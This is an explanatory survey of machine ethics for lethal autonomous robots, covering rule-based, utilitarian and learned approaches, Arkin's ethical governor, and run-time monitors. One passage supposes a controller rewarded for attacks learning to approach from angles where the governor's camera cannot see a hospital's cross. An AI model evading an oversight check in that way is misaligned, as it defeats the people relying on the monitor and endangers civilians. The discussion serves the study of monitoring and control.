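A functionally moral robot can assess moral considerations for itself, to some degree. According to a review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a machine would monitor its behaviour for harms it might cause and duties it might neglect, but would not have to be conscious. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) said the distinction between operational and functional morality was not meant to be strict. Operational morality generally suits machines that have few options in a fairly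 closed environment, while machines in more open environments need to detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly.

Lin and colleagues thought that operational morality would not be enough for many robots, because robots were gaining autonomy, would meet situations that nobody had anticipated, and ran software too complex for engineers to predict. Before the Tornado shootdown of 2003, for example, programmers had decided how the Patriot system should respond to an anti-radiation missile, but they had not allowed for a friendly jet that matched their description of one.

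The magazine Philosophy Now puts the threshold for functional morality at the point where designers can no longer predict how a machine will respond to new inputs. But weighing moral considerations makes a machine even harder to predict. A gun that fires at everything above a set speed is crude, but its operators know what it will do. If it also weighed the chance that the object was an airliner, it might make fewer terrible mistakes, but its operators would find it harder to predict when it would fire.

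### Programming duties

In a top-down approach, engineers start with an ethical theory or a set of rules, work out what a computer would need to apply it, and design the software to match. The simplest version is a list of duties. To find duties, Immanuel Kant proposed stating the intention behind an act, imagining that everyone acted on it, and rejecting the act if the intention would then undermine itself. Theft fails this test because if everyone stole, the idea of property would collapse and there would be nothing to steal. Kant also prohibited treating people merely as a means to an end.

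A program would have trouble with Kant's test because one act fits many descriptions. "Shoot an enemy who is attacking" and "shoot a man who is holding a rifle" may describe the same shot, and the result can depend on which one the program tests. The theory is also strict in ways that do not suit war. A robot that must never deceive anyone might have to refuse to set up decoys, even though the laws of war allow them.

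People often suggest the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. No weapon could follow the first law, since its purpose is to injure people. Lin and colleagues discussed the laws anyway, because attempts to repair them show how rules go wrong:

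- A robot could obey the first law as far as it knew and still hand someone a glass of contaminated water. Asimov later limited the law to harm the robot knows about. A criminal could then have one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, without any of them knowing the plan.
- The words about inaction would keep a robot busy preventing every small risk to anyone nearby. Without them, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, watch a non-combatant wander into the line of fire and do nothing, although it could easily stop.

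In 1994 Roger Clarke expanded the list to seven laws, and admitted that serious problems remained.

Rules can also conflict, as when two people give a robot opposite orders. Ranking the rules resolves some conflicts, but not one between two orders of equal rank. Engineers could instead have the robot weigh rules against each other as reasons of different strengths. No rule would then be absolute, and Lin and colleagues worried that this might allow behaviour that designers should prohibit.

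They suggested that the biggest challenge might be recognising when a rule applies. Their example was a medic or surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter. A patrol robot that sees someone with a knife bending over a wounded soldier from its own side may be looking at a medic about to cut away a sleeve, whom the laws of war protect, or an enemy about to kill the soldier. Asimov's first law would leave the robot stuck, because shooting would injure a human and holding fire might allow one to come to harm.

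The laws of war are easier to program here, because they mostly prohibit attacks and seldom require them. Programmers could add a rule that the robot must hold fire when in doubt, and waiting would break no prohibition. But if the figure is an enemy, the soldier dies. An enemy who learned of the rule could also pose as a medic.

Even this rule works only if the software can detect doubt. A programmer who never thought of battlefield surgery might classify anyone with a blade within a metre of a wounded comrade as an attacker. The robot would then shoot the medic without registering any doubt. Lin and colleagues thought a robot could avoid such errors only if it had extensive information about human psychology, the surrounding situation and the exceptions to its rules, and if someone kept that information up to date.

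### Calculating consequences

Utilitarianism replaces the list of duties with one principle, to choose the action that does the most good overall. It looks easy to program. The robot lists its possible actions, predicts the results of each, adds up the good and bad, and picks the action with the best total. Duties can't conflict, because everything counts towards the same total.

Let p be the probability that the figure with the knife is a medic. Suppose that if the robot shoots a medic, the patient dies too, and that if it fails to shoot an enemy, the soldier dies. If the designers give the enemy's life no value, the expected loss is 2p lives if the robot shoots and 1 − p if it waits. The robot should therefore shoot whenever 2p is less than 1 − p, or whenever p is below one third. It would fire at a figure who had a 30 percent chance of being a medic. If the designers instead valued the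 enemy's life equally, the expected loss from shooting would be 2p + (1 − p), which is never less than the expected loss from waiting, so the robot would never fire.

So the designers' choice of whose welfare to count settles the answer before the robot calculates anything. Lin and colleagues listed that choice among the problems engineers would have to solve first, along with how to represent good and harm as numbers and how far ahead the robot should look.

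The computation needed to look ahead grows rapidly with each step. If a robot has five options at each step and the people around it can respond in four ways, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 20. Six steps produce 64 million futures, which a computer that checks a million a second could finish in about a minute. Ten steps produce about 10 trillion, which would take the same computer almost four months. A computer a thousand times faster would still need nearly three hours, which is too long to save the soldier. Allen and Wallach called this sort of problem a "computational black hole", meaning that nobody could gather and process all the information that the rules require.

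The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a more favourable view, that researchers have already shown a program can compute right actions from a form of utilitarianism, and that machines would do moral arithmetic more reliably than people. But the arithmetic is the easy part. A computer that does it correctly may still shoot the medic if its estimates of p and of the value of each life are poor.

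The robot doesn't have to examine every possible future. Lin and colleagues noted that people make rough moral evaluations without calculating everything, and thought a robot might do the same, particularly if it only had to match human decisions. Chess programs already look ahead a limited number of moves and score the resulting position. Their designers can check those scores against who wins, but there is no comparable record of which battlefield decisions did the most good.

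Even a perfect calculation could recommend something monstrous. Lin and colleagues gave the standard example of executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. A military equivalent would be deliberately bombing a residential district because the shock was expected to end the war sooner and save more people than the bombing killed. The duty of distinction forbids this however many lives it would save. Designers who wanted a lawful robot would have to restore fixed prohibitions, and would again face the difficulties of deciding when they apply.

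### Training without a theory

The bottom-up approach lets a machine acquire acceptable behaviour through training and feedback. Lin and colleagues traced it partly to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had described how children learn about morality, so a robot might go through something similar. In October 2008, Wallach and Allen rated this strategy "promising", subject to a few technological breakthroughs, and gave both fixed rules and single principles a "moderate" chance. These ratings were informed guesses about what would keep machines from harming people, not test results.

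Another method imitates evolution. Engineers create many versions of a control program, run them all through simulated missions and score the results. They then alter and combine the best versions to make a new generation, and repeat the process. For an ethical robot, the score would have to measure morality. Lin and colleagues summed up this difficulty in the slogan "survival of the most moral". Nobody can say what "most moral" means without already relying on a judgment about what is moral.

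Designers who use learning don't have to write down how a robot should behave, but they still have to recognise good behaviour and reward it. If they scored each version of the robot by how few civilians it kills, one that never leaves its base might score highest. If they added points for completing missions, they would have to decide how many points a civilian life is worth, which is the question that makes proportionality hard. If a panel of officers scored the conduct they observed, the process would favour robots that look good to officers.

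To train a robot on the knife case, engineers might collect 10,000 pictures of people holding blades and bending over the wounded, of whom 9,900 are medics and 100 are attackers. A network that labels everyone a medic would be right 99 percent of the time but miss every attacker. The engineers can correct this by penalising a missed attacker more heavily than a mislabelled medic. However, when they choose the size of the penalty, they decide how many medics they would risk to save one soldier, much as a utilitarian designer has to.

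If a robot that follows written rules shoots a medic, investigators can trace which rule and which sensor reading led to the shot. Lin and colleagues pointed out that the patterns a neural network learns don't show why it chose an action. Today's language models can produce an explanation on request, but it may not describe the calculation behind the choice. This makes it harder to predict what a robot will do, as well as to assign blame, because engineers who don't know why it spared one medic can't be confident that it will spare others.

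According to Lin and colleagues, training also works best when a system has one clear goal, and a combat robot has several. They added that in a new situation, a purely trained robot can fall back only on rules it has learned from experience. In 2008 they considered learning methods too rudimentary to teach a robot morality. The methods have improved enormously since, but it is still unclear what designers should reward.

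### The virtuous robot

Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid of some top-down rules and learning. They argued that people work this way too, with some tendencies from evolution, a good deal of instruction, and habits learned from others. They described the result in terms of virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that focuses on an agent's character rather than on which rule covers an act.

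Lin and colleagues tied virtues to roles. Good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman because it helps him do his job. A military robot would need to be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies, and reliable in telling them apart, including in situations its programmers had not foreseen. This ruled out an alternative they considered, making machines basically altruistic and letting them learn how to help people. But a role can itself be bad. A hitman may do his job better without a conscience, so they required that a true virtue also contribute to human life as a whole.

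Allen described how such a machine might work. Training would give it quick, fundamentally sound reactions. The machine would then check the outcomes against its principles, and if it found that it had harmed someone or violated a right, it would retrain its reactions or revise the principles. He thought rules alone were too inflexible even for ordinary tasks, since a robot should normally ask before borrowing a tool but sometimes should take one without asking. He conceded that self-correction was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the project becomes science fiction.

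For the figure with the knife, the trained part of a hybrid would estimate the probability that the figure is a medic, and a written rule would forbid shooting unless the estimate was below, say, 1 percent. This is better than either method alone because the programmers don't have to describe every kind of medic, and the network can't trade a medic's life against some other goal. But if the medic is wearing unfamiliar grey overalls, the network might estimate the probability at half a percent, and the rule would then permit the shot. The rule can't correct the estimate, so the unpredictability of the learned part still affects when the robot shoots. Only rules that don't depend on the estimate, such as a limit on where the robot may fire, would be unaffected.

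Self-correction would make the robot even harder to predict. After killing the medic, the robot might retrain itself to be more careful about grey overalls. Because the same internal settings handle many kinds of scene, the retraining might also change how it responds to farmers with sickles. Freezing the trained part would prevent this, but the robot would lose much of the flexibility that made the design attractive.

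Lin and colleagues expected a virtuous character to make a robot's conduct stable enough for officers to rely on, but they offered no test of this. Character helps people predict one another partly because people have long experience with each other. A robot that acted gently in a thousand training scenes might have learned something that resembles gentleness only in those scenes.

Their more modest practical recommendation for the foreseeable future was to give a robot a partial character and make sure it enters only situations that character can handle. Its virtue would probably be steadfast obedience to the laws of war and the rules of engagement, in place of a full morality. Such a robot would differ little from an operationally moral one. Wallach and Allen had given "extremely low" odds to keeping all machines out of situations with unpredictable consequences, mainly because customers,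 businesses and governments want machines that do more. An army can at least keep its robots out of a town, though it will be under pressure to send them in.

### The objection that moral judgment is not codifiable

Codifiability is the claim that a finite set of rules can capture correct moral judgment. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser rejected this claim and based an objection to autonomous weapons on that rejection. The blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) lays out their argument in two premises: an autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, and moral judgment is not codifiable. It follows that an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

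Purves and his co-authors relied on several moral philosophers for the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". He thought that however subtle a code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. Others have argued that people need judgment to apply a principle. If programmers write a second rule for when to apply the first, the robot will need a third rule for when to apply the second, and so on.

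The objection applies to all future machines, not just those of 2015. Purves and his co-authors admitted that either premise might be mistaken, but held that if both are true, no advance in engineering will change them. Philosophical Disquisitions found both premises too uncertain to persuade everyone to give up the weapons. Bellaby (2021) reached a conclusion similar to Purves's in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, arguing that restrictions in their coding keep autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents.

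A machine might still make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Purves and his co-authors distinguished three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, judging them wrongly, and carrying out a good decision badly, for instance too late. They conceded that machines might do better on the facts and the execution. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound judgment who picks a morally wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine without judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. The percentages are invented, so they show only that a lack of judgment need not mean worse results. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* makes the same comparison, following Arkin, and calls humans "notoriously unreliable systems". Purves and his co-authors answered mainly that fighters must also act for the right reasons, which is a separate objection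 about moral choice.

### Learned judgment, written law and narrow tasks

The blog post also disputes the first premise. Programmers do not have to write down moral principles if a machine can infer its own from many examples. Training might then capture judgment that nobody can put into rules.

This reply shows that "codifiable" has two meanings. It can mean that people can state the rules of morality. McDowell may well be right that they can't, but a trained machine doesn't need them to. It can also mean that some finite program could reproduce good judgment. A machine does need morality to be codifiable in this sense, because a frozen network is a finite program made of numbers. McDowell's argument was about codes that thoughtful people draw up, so it doesn't establish that no network could reproduce good judgment. To rule that out, Purves and his co-authors would need their further claim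 that judgment depends on something like consciousness or practical wisdom, which they thought no computer could have.

Still, the possibility of such a network is not evidence that anyone has built one. When Vals AI tested AI models in 2026, several companies' models marked surrendering soldiers as targets, even though the models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Engineers who rely on training also give up the traceable reasons that written rules provide.

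Others reply that armies already work from a written code. Soldiers follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and courts judge them by those rules, not by a complete theory of morality. MacIntosh's *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) goes further and argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating it, which by implication includes automating the laws of war.

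The reply works well for some rules and badly for others. A list of protected hospitals with their map coordinates is already close to a program. The ban on "excessive" civilian harm is also written down, but its drafters left people to judge what counts as excessive. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the correct interpretation of a law in a specific situation is often open to dispute, and that rules of engagement leave many decisions to the soldier's best judgment. Schieman (2022) quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and suggested that law-abiding weapons might be difficult to build even if states ought to build them.

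People can make some of the ethical judgments for the robot. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) cites the ethicist George Lucas for the view that morality and legality are properties of the whole system, including its people, and not of its mechanical parts alone. A commander could judge whether an attack is proportionate and then send a robot to carry it out. This works well as long as conditions stay as the commander expected. But if a school bus stops beside the target after the robot has lost contact, only the robot could reassess the attack.

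A robot with a narrow task may need few enough rules to avoid McDowell's objection, which concerned an adult's whole moral outlook. Wallach and Allen thought that rules could restrict robots successfully in very limited contexts. *Robots and Respect*, an article that finds autonomous targeting ethically problematic, grants that the case for it in specific restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. A robot that destroys sea mines in a closed shipping lane might need only a description of a mine, a boundary and a rule to stop if a diver appears.

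A robot on a street has no such short list, since the figure with the knife could appear on any patrol. Even for the mine-clearing robot, someone has to decide whether the lane is closed and the rules still fit the conditions there. No one has to program that decision if a person makes it before each mission.

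## The ethical governor: a rule-based prototype tested in simulation

Arkin's team at Georgia Tech wrote software that decides only whether an armed robot may carry out an attack proposed by the rest of its software. This component, the ethical governor, compares each proposed attack with coded rules from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that break them. By 2009 the team had a prototype running in MissionLab, its simulator for robot missions.

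The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set bounds. In Arkin's design, the robot's ordinary control software corresponds to the engine. Arkin deliberately placed the governor between that software and the weapons so that every lethal command must pass a second check before the robot fires. The governor depends little on the robot's planning software, so engineers could add it to many kinds of robot, including those that only react and have no planner.

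When the governor blocks an attack, it replaces the command with a non-lethal one. In the prototype, the aircraft carried on with its mission. The governor also reports which rule stopped the attack, so that the planner or a human commander can try something else.

### What a coded rule contains

The governor stores each rule as a short record. One field marks the rule as a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it, and another holds the rule in a logical form that the software can evaluate. The record also contains the rule's origin, a brief description and a full one for human readers, and a category, such as proportionality, that helps put the rules in order. A switch makes the rule active or inactive for the current mission.

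In one of the team's examples, the full description prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". The prohibition applies if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty (the first term) and the target is near a cultural landmark (the second).

The rule as described protects a building, but the formula protects anyone close to it, including enemy soldiers. Somebody also had to decide what distance counts as close, since the law doesn't specify one. Writing for the UN's disarmament office in UNODA (2017), Arkin listed vague terms and conflicts between rules among the acknowledged difficulties of machine ethics. In the governor, people deal with the vagueness in advance, when they write the formulas and the code that determines whether each term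 is true.

The laws of war go into a long-term memory that stays the same from mission to mission, and changing it requires permission from two people. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement, since the laws of war do not require anyone to attack.

### The order of the checks

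The governor considers an attack only if commanders have authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then works through four checks:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it could move to get a better view.
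2. **Prohibitions.** The governor evaluates every active prohibition, and a single one that applies is enough to block the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is supposed to reclassify him as a non-combatant and call friendly troops to take him prisoner.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation has to apply, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged".
4. **Proportionality.** The software looks for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within a permitted level.

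If I means that the target is sufficiently identified, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies and P means that the proportionality check succeeds, the robot may fire only when

I ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ P

is true. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not".

Unlike a soldier, who may usually fire on a lawful target without an order to attack it, the robot may fire only when it has an obligation to do so. Prohibitions always override obligations, so the robot holds fire whenever the two conflict. This removes some of the trouble with conflicting rules, but the governor does not account for the harm that holding fire may cause, such as the death of the wounded soldier in the knife case.

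Engineers could verify this logic by checking every case. If the rules use 20 true-or-false terms, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a computer could confirm that the robot never fires in any of them where a prohibition applies. The result would hold regardless of which software proposed the attack, just as a chess program can list the legal moves correctly however it ranks them.

### Weighing civilian harm

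The proportionality check starts with the weapon most effective against the target. For each release point that would destroy the target, the software tests the prohibitions again, using the area the weapon would damage. It then estimates "carnage", the team's term for the total of structural damage and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the release point with the lowest total and checks whether the target's military importance justifies the harm. If the harm is too great, it repeats the search with a less powerful weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon is left.

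The prototype used this table to decide how much collateral damage was acceptable:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

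Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a proposal for real missions. The table's structure is more revealing. At level 5 it sets no limit on civilian harm, since "high" has no upper bound. People decide what counts as excessive twice before the robot takes off, when they fill in the table and when they grade the target.

The search can also miss the least harmful attack, because it begins with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes. In the team's invented figures for a small convoy, a 500-pound bomb was 90 percent effective and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile was 20 percent effective, with a radius of 20 feet, so the bomb endangered an area 10,000 times as large. If the 20 percent is the chance that one missile destroys the convoy, and the shots are independent, four missiles would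 succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might prefer that to the bomb, but the software would never consider the missiles once the bomb had passed.

### Two simulated attacks

The team described two demonstrations in detail. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two bombs flew a fixed route over two zones where it had permission to attack. Targets in the area had a military necessity of 2. For the demonstration, the drone's ordinary software proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

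In the first scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside an attack zone and the drone had identified them confidently. The governor applied the prohibition because it counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark. It blocked the attack and reported the reason to the planner.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition initially ruled out the attack, and the obligation to engage convoys applied. The software rejected a release point from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital, then found one that spared both buildings, and the governor permitted the attack. The bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The table allowed that risk partly because someone had assigned the convoy a necessity of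 2. At necessity 1, the governor would have blocked the same bomb.

In one scenario, being near a cemetery protected the soldiers completely, while in the other, being near a hospital only changed where the bomb would fall. The team either wrote the two rules in different forms or used different distances. Both versions may be defensible, but a lawyer reading only the descriptions of the rules would not have predicted the difference.

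These demonstrations show that the components worked together. The software could apply a coded rule to a simulated scene, stop an attack and give the reason, and alter another attack to reduce the damage. That is an achievement for a small project, and it shows that at least part of the laws of war can be put into a program.

The two test scenarios cannot be used to estimate how often the governor would fail, because the team built them around the rules it had coded instead of sampling the situations a drone would meet in war. Even if they had been random trials, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent, since a governor that failed that often would still pass both about 5 percent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The team also did not compare the governor's decisions with those of soldiers or military lawyers.

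In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin called his group's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described them as "baby-steps" and said he had no solution that an army could field.

### If the target is not what the robot thinks

In both scenarios, the drone identified its targets correctly, which Arkin's team acknowledged was a major assumption of the research. The team believed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle, and to judge sensibly how certain each identification is. The governor depends on these abilities, but they are not part of it.

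A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose a robot watches 5,000 people in a town where one person in 50 is a combatant, and its classifier is right 99 percent of the time for combatants and civilians alike. It correctly flags 99 of the 100 combatants but also flags 49 of the 4,900 civilians, so about a third of the 148 people it flags as combatants are civilians.

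The certainty threshold would help if the robot's certainty were realistic. If the robot accounted for how rare combatants were in the town, it would calculate about a 67 percent chance that a flagged person was a combatant, and a threshold of 95 percent would stop it from firing. But if engineers had trained the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, the robot would calculate a 99 percent chance from the same reading. The threshold would then not stop it from firing on any of the 49 flagged civilians.

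A second look may repeat the first look's errors, since a woman whose broom looks like a rifle will probably still be carrying it a minute later. If the errors were independent, a second look would help a great deal, and only about one flagged person in 200 would be a civilian.

For civilians to make up 1 percent of the people flagged after a single look, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 4,900. To confirm an error rate that low by the rule of three, testers would need to show it about 14,700 civilians, in conditions like those in the town, and it would have to flag none of them.

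Once the civilian is mislabeled as an enemy fighter, several later checks also go wrong. A rule that requires the robot to engage enemy fighters seems to apply to him, while prohibitions on attacking civilians seem not to. The proportionality check counts his death as an enemy casualty, so it may record no collateral damage. The governor would still stop the robot from shooting him outside the attack zone or beside a known hospital, because those rules depend on where he is.

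Rules about location are therefore the most promising part of the design. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the example of the October 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A drone with Arkin's software would typically carry the coordinates of hospitals, schools and monuments where it may not fire, and it could also look for a red cross painted on a roof. Coordinates are the more reliable safeguard if someone has loaded them and the drone knows its own position. Relying on the painted cross again requires the drone to recognise what it sees, though a large symbol on a roof is much easier to recognise than a civilian.

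### Sharkey's objections

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Sharkey (2012) made the governor's dependence on perception central to his case for a ban. He called it a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet developed. He wrote that the governor could not by itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier.

Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors could detect a human being but not much more. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to work from, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. And robots lacked the common sense to interpret what they saw.

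His complaint about sensors is the most dated, because image recognition has improved enormously since 2012. The missing definition is also less of an obstacle for a trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples. People still have to label the examples, though, and may disagree about how to classify a man digging by a road. Common sense remains a serious problem, as the Vals AI tests of 2026 showed.

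Sharkey exaggerated when he wrote that the governor had no inference engine. The prototype had a simple one, which applied the logical rules to the evidence. It could establish that a prohibition applied, though not work out why armed men might be at a funeral.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce the damage from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well, and the US military already had software for that. In an attack near a school with 200 children, such software might mean that 50 children die instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve. Sharkey held that only an accountable human commander could make that judgment.

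The governor's search for a release point addresses the easy problem, and its table contains an answer to the hard one that people supplied. A commander decides how much harm a target is worth, which a supporter could say is exactly what Sharkey wanted. However, the commander decides this for a whole grade of targets before the mission, without having seen the taxi. How much human judgment this arrangement preserves depends on how closely the actual attack resembles the ones the commander had in mind.

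Sharkey also objected to the name. He imagined a care home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the authorities make him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He feared that words like "ethical" and "humane" would lead politicians and officers to credit robots with abilities they do not have. He quotes a similar warning from the Defense Science Board in 2012, that treating unmanned systems as able to reason about morality distracts from designing proper rules of engagement.

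This is a good reason to describe the governor more plainly, perhaps as a filter on firing commands. It is a weaker reason not to build one, since the thermostat in Sharkey's story keeps the residents warm whether or not anyone calls it ethical.

### Matthias on who controls the governor

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Matthias (2011) argued that the comparison with Watt's device is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run within its limits, but an army that installs an ethical governor also wants to win, and the governor will sometimes block an attack the army wants to make. Matthias thought this conflict of interests made effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

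"Impossible" seems too strong, since armies already restrain themselves with lawyers and courts-martial. But the design gives an army many ways to loosen the restraint. Its staff could switch off a rule for a mission, lower the certainty threshold or raise a target's military necessity from 2 to 5. Operators could also overrule the governor directly. According to Communications of the ACM, a companion component would explain why the robot was refusing to fire, and two people would then have to approve the attack. Military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. The safeguard is sensible, but the approvers and lawyers would all work for the same military.

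In the German-language interview *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Reisener and Lehr (2012) asked Matthias about these plans. He wanted independent third parties to write the moral software and the public to be able to inspect it, because otherwise only a small group of developers would know what the robot would do. But an enemy who read the published code would learn exactly how close to a cemetery his troops had to stay.

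Matthias also doubted that rules of engagement were fit to serve as moral instructions. He pointed to two of the rules for Kosovo that Arkin had cited in his book. One protected civilians and civilian objects from attack. The other made enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias took to include airliners. The governor's order of checks would resolve this particular contradiction by giving precedence to the prohibition on attacking civilian objects, but only if the robot had recognised the aircraft as an airliner.

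His remaining objection was that correcting departures from a reference action leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin did want robots that could refuse unethical orders. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports a talk in which he told Army researchers, "I don't know how to program a robot to be good," but said he knew how to add constraints that would make it refuse in some circumstances. Such a robot can refuse only on grounds that someone has stored in it. If an army deleted the prohibition on shooting prisoners, the governor would no longer block the shot, though some soldiers would still refuse to fire.

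### Arkin's narrower claim

Arkin conceded much of this. In the same talk, he said that roboticists could not give robots human moral reasoning "any time soon". He proposed looking for narrow circumstances in which they could define the right actions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and protecting a perimeter. He called this "bounded morality". Arkin (2015) defined it as keeping to moral standards within the situations for which a system was designed. He thought that a robot did not need full human moral faculties to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

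He also argued that armies should use such robots only in intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency, and only alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. He supported a moratorium until researchers had found out whether the technology could protect civilians, but opposed a permanent ban before that was known. In 2017, he estimated that ethical software was probably a decade or two away from use on the battlefield.

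Restricting robots to wars between states can reduce the share of civilians among the people they flag, even with the same software, because more of the people they see are combatants. If half are combatants, the 99-percent classifier from the town wrongly flags one civilian for every 99 combatants it catches, so civilians make up 1 percent of the people flagged, down from a third in the town.

Some of the three missions are narrower than others. On a closed perimeter, a robot can identify targets largely by their location, as South Korea's sentry gun does. A sniper's muzzle flash is good evidence that someone fired from a particular window, but not that the shooter is still there or alone. Room clearing is the least convincing example of a narrow mission. The room is small, but it may hold a family, a fighter with his hands half raised, or both, and the robot would have to tell them apart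 within seconds.

Arkin and Sharkey agreed more about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Arkin listed target discrimination, and recognising people who are out of the fight, among the profound challenges still to be solved. Sharkey accepted that robots might manage limited discrimination in tightly constrained circumstances within 50 years. They differed more over whether armies would respect the constraints, which mattered because a governor could hold a robot to a narrow mission only while its owners left the settings alone. Arkin wanted a careful, gradual introduction, but Sharkey expected a state that was losing a war to deploy its robots whether or not they were ready.

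### The governor on a robot that learns

The prototype did not learn, but an engineer could attach the same governor to a robot that did. Even if online learning made the robot more aggressive with each patrol, the boundary of the attack zone and the coordinates of the hospital would restrict it as firmly as on the first day. The governor therefore partly addresses Lin and colleagues' worry about learning, as long as its description of the attack is correct.

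If training has taught the classifier to mistake men carrying long tools for riflemen, the governor will receive the label "combatant, 99 percent" and apply its rules as if the men were combatants. It has no separate view of the street, so any correction would have to come from outside intelligence. Arkin's design allowed a military network to supply intelligence that might contradict the label, but his team had not settled how to combine the two.

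Learning also creates a risk that the prototype could not have shown. Suppose engineers keep training the controller with the governor attached, and reward it for completed attacks. Blocked attacks would bring no reward, so the controller may come to favour attacks that the governor permits. It might learn to approach from angles at which the camera cannot see the red cross on a hospital roof, much as the program in the boat race learned to circle the lagoon. The governor would permit those attacks because it would have no evidence of a hospital. Stored coordinates would prevent this for listed hospitals, but not for a field hospital set up that morning.

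## Later software and tests: bounding learned behaviour and measuring ethical performance

The ethical governor is one of many designs in which simple software oversees complicated software. Engineers have developed the idea furthest for aircraft and vehicles, where the main danger is a collision. A run-time monitor is a separate program that overrides a learned controller when the controller is about to cross a set limit. Airliners use a similar arrangement without learned software. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

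*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that controllers that depend on learned perception should not have unlimited authority over safety-critical behaviour. The backup that replaces such a controller can be much cruder, and may only be able to brake, hover or slow down.

### How a monitor decides when to step in

Suppose a robot truck is driving at 10 metres per second towards a line it must not cross, such as the edge of a hospital's grounds. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Twice a second, the software goes through four steps:

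1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "keep going at this speed".
2. The monitor calculates where the truck would be half a second later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the truck could still stop before the line from there.
4. If it could, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over and brakes.

When the truck is 18 metres from the line, keeping going would leave 13 metres, which is enough, so the monitor allows it. Half a second later, keeping going would leave only 8 metres. The backup brakes at once, and the truck stops 3 metres short of the line. For a truck at distance d and speed v, with braking rate b and a time t between checks, the monitor allows it to keep going only if

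d − vt ≥ v² / 2b.

The monitor has to look ahead because a crash can become unavoidable before the vehicle has broken any rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

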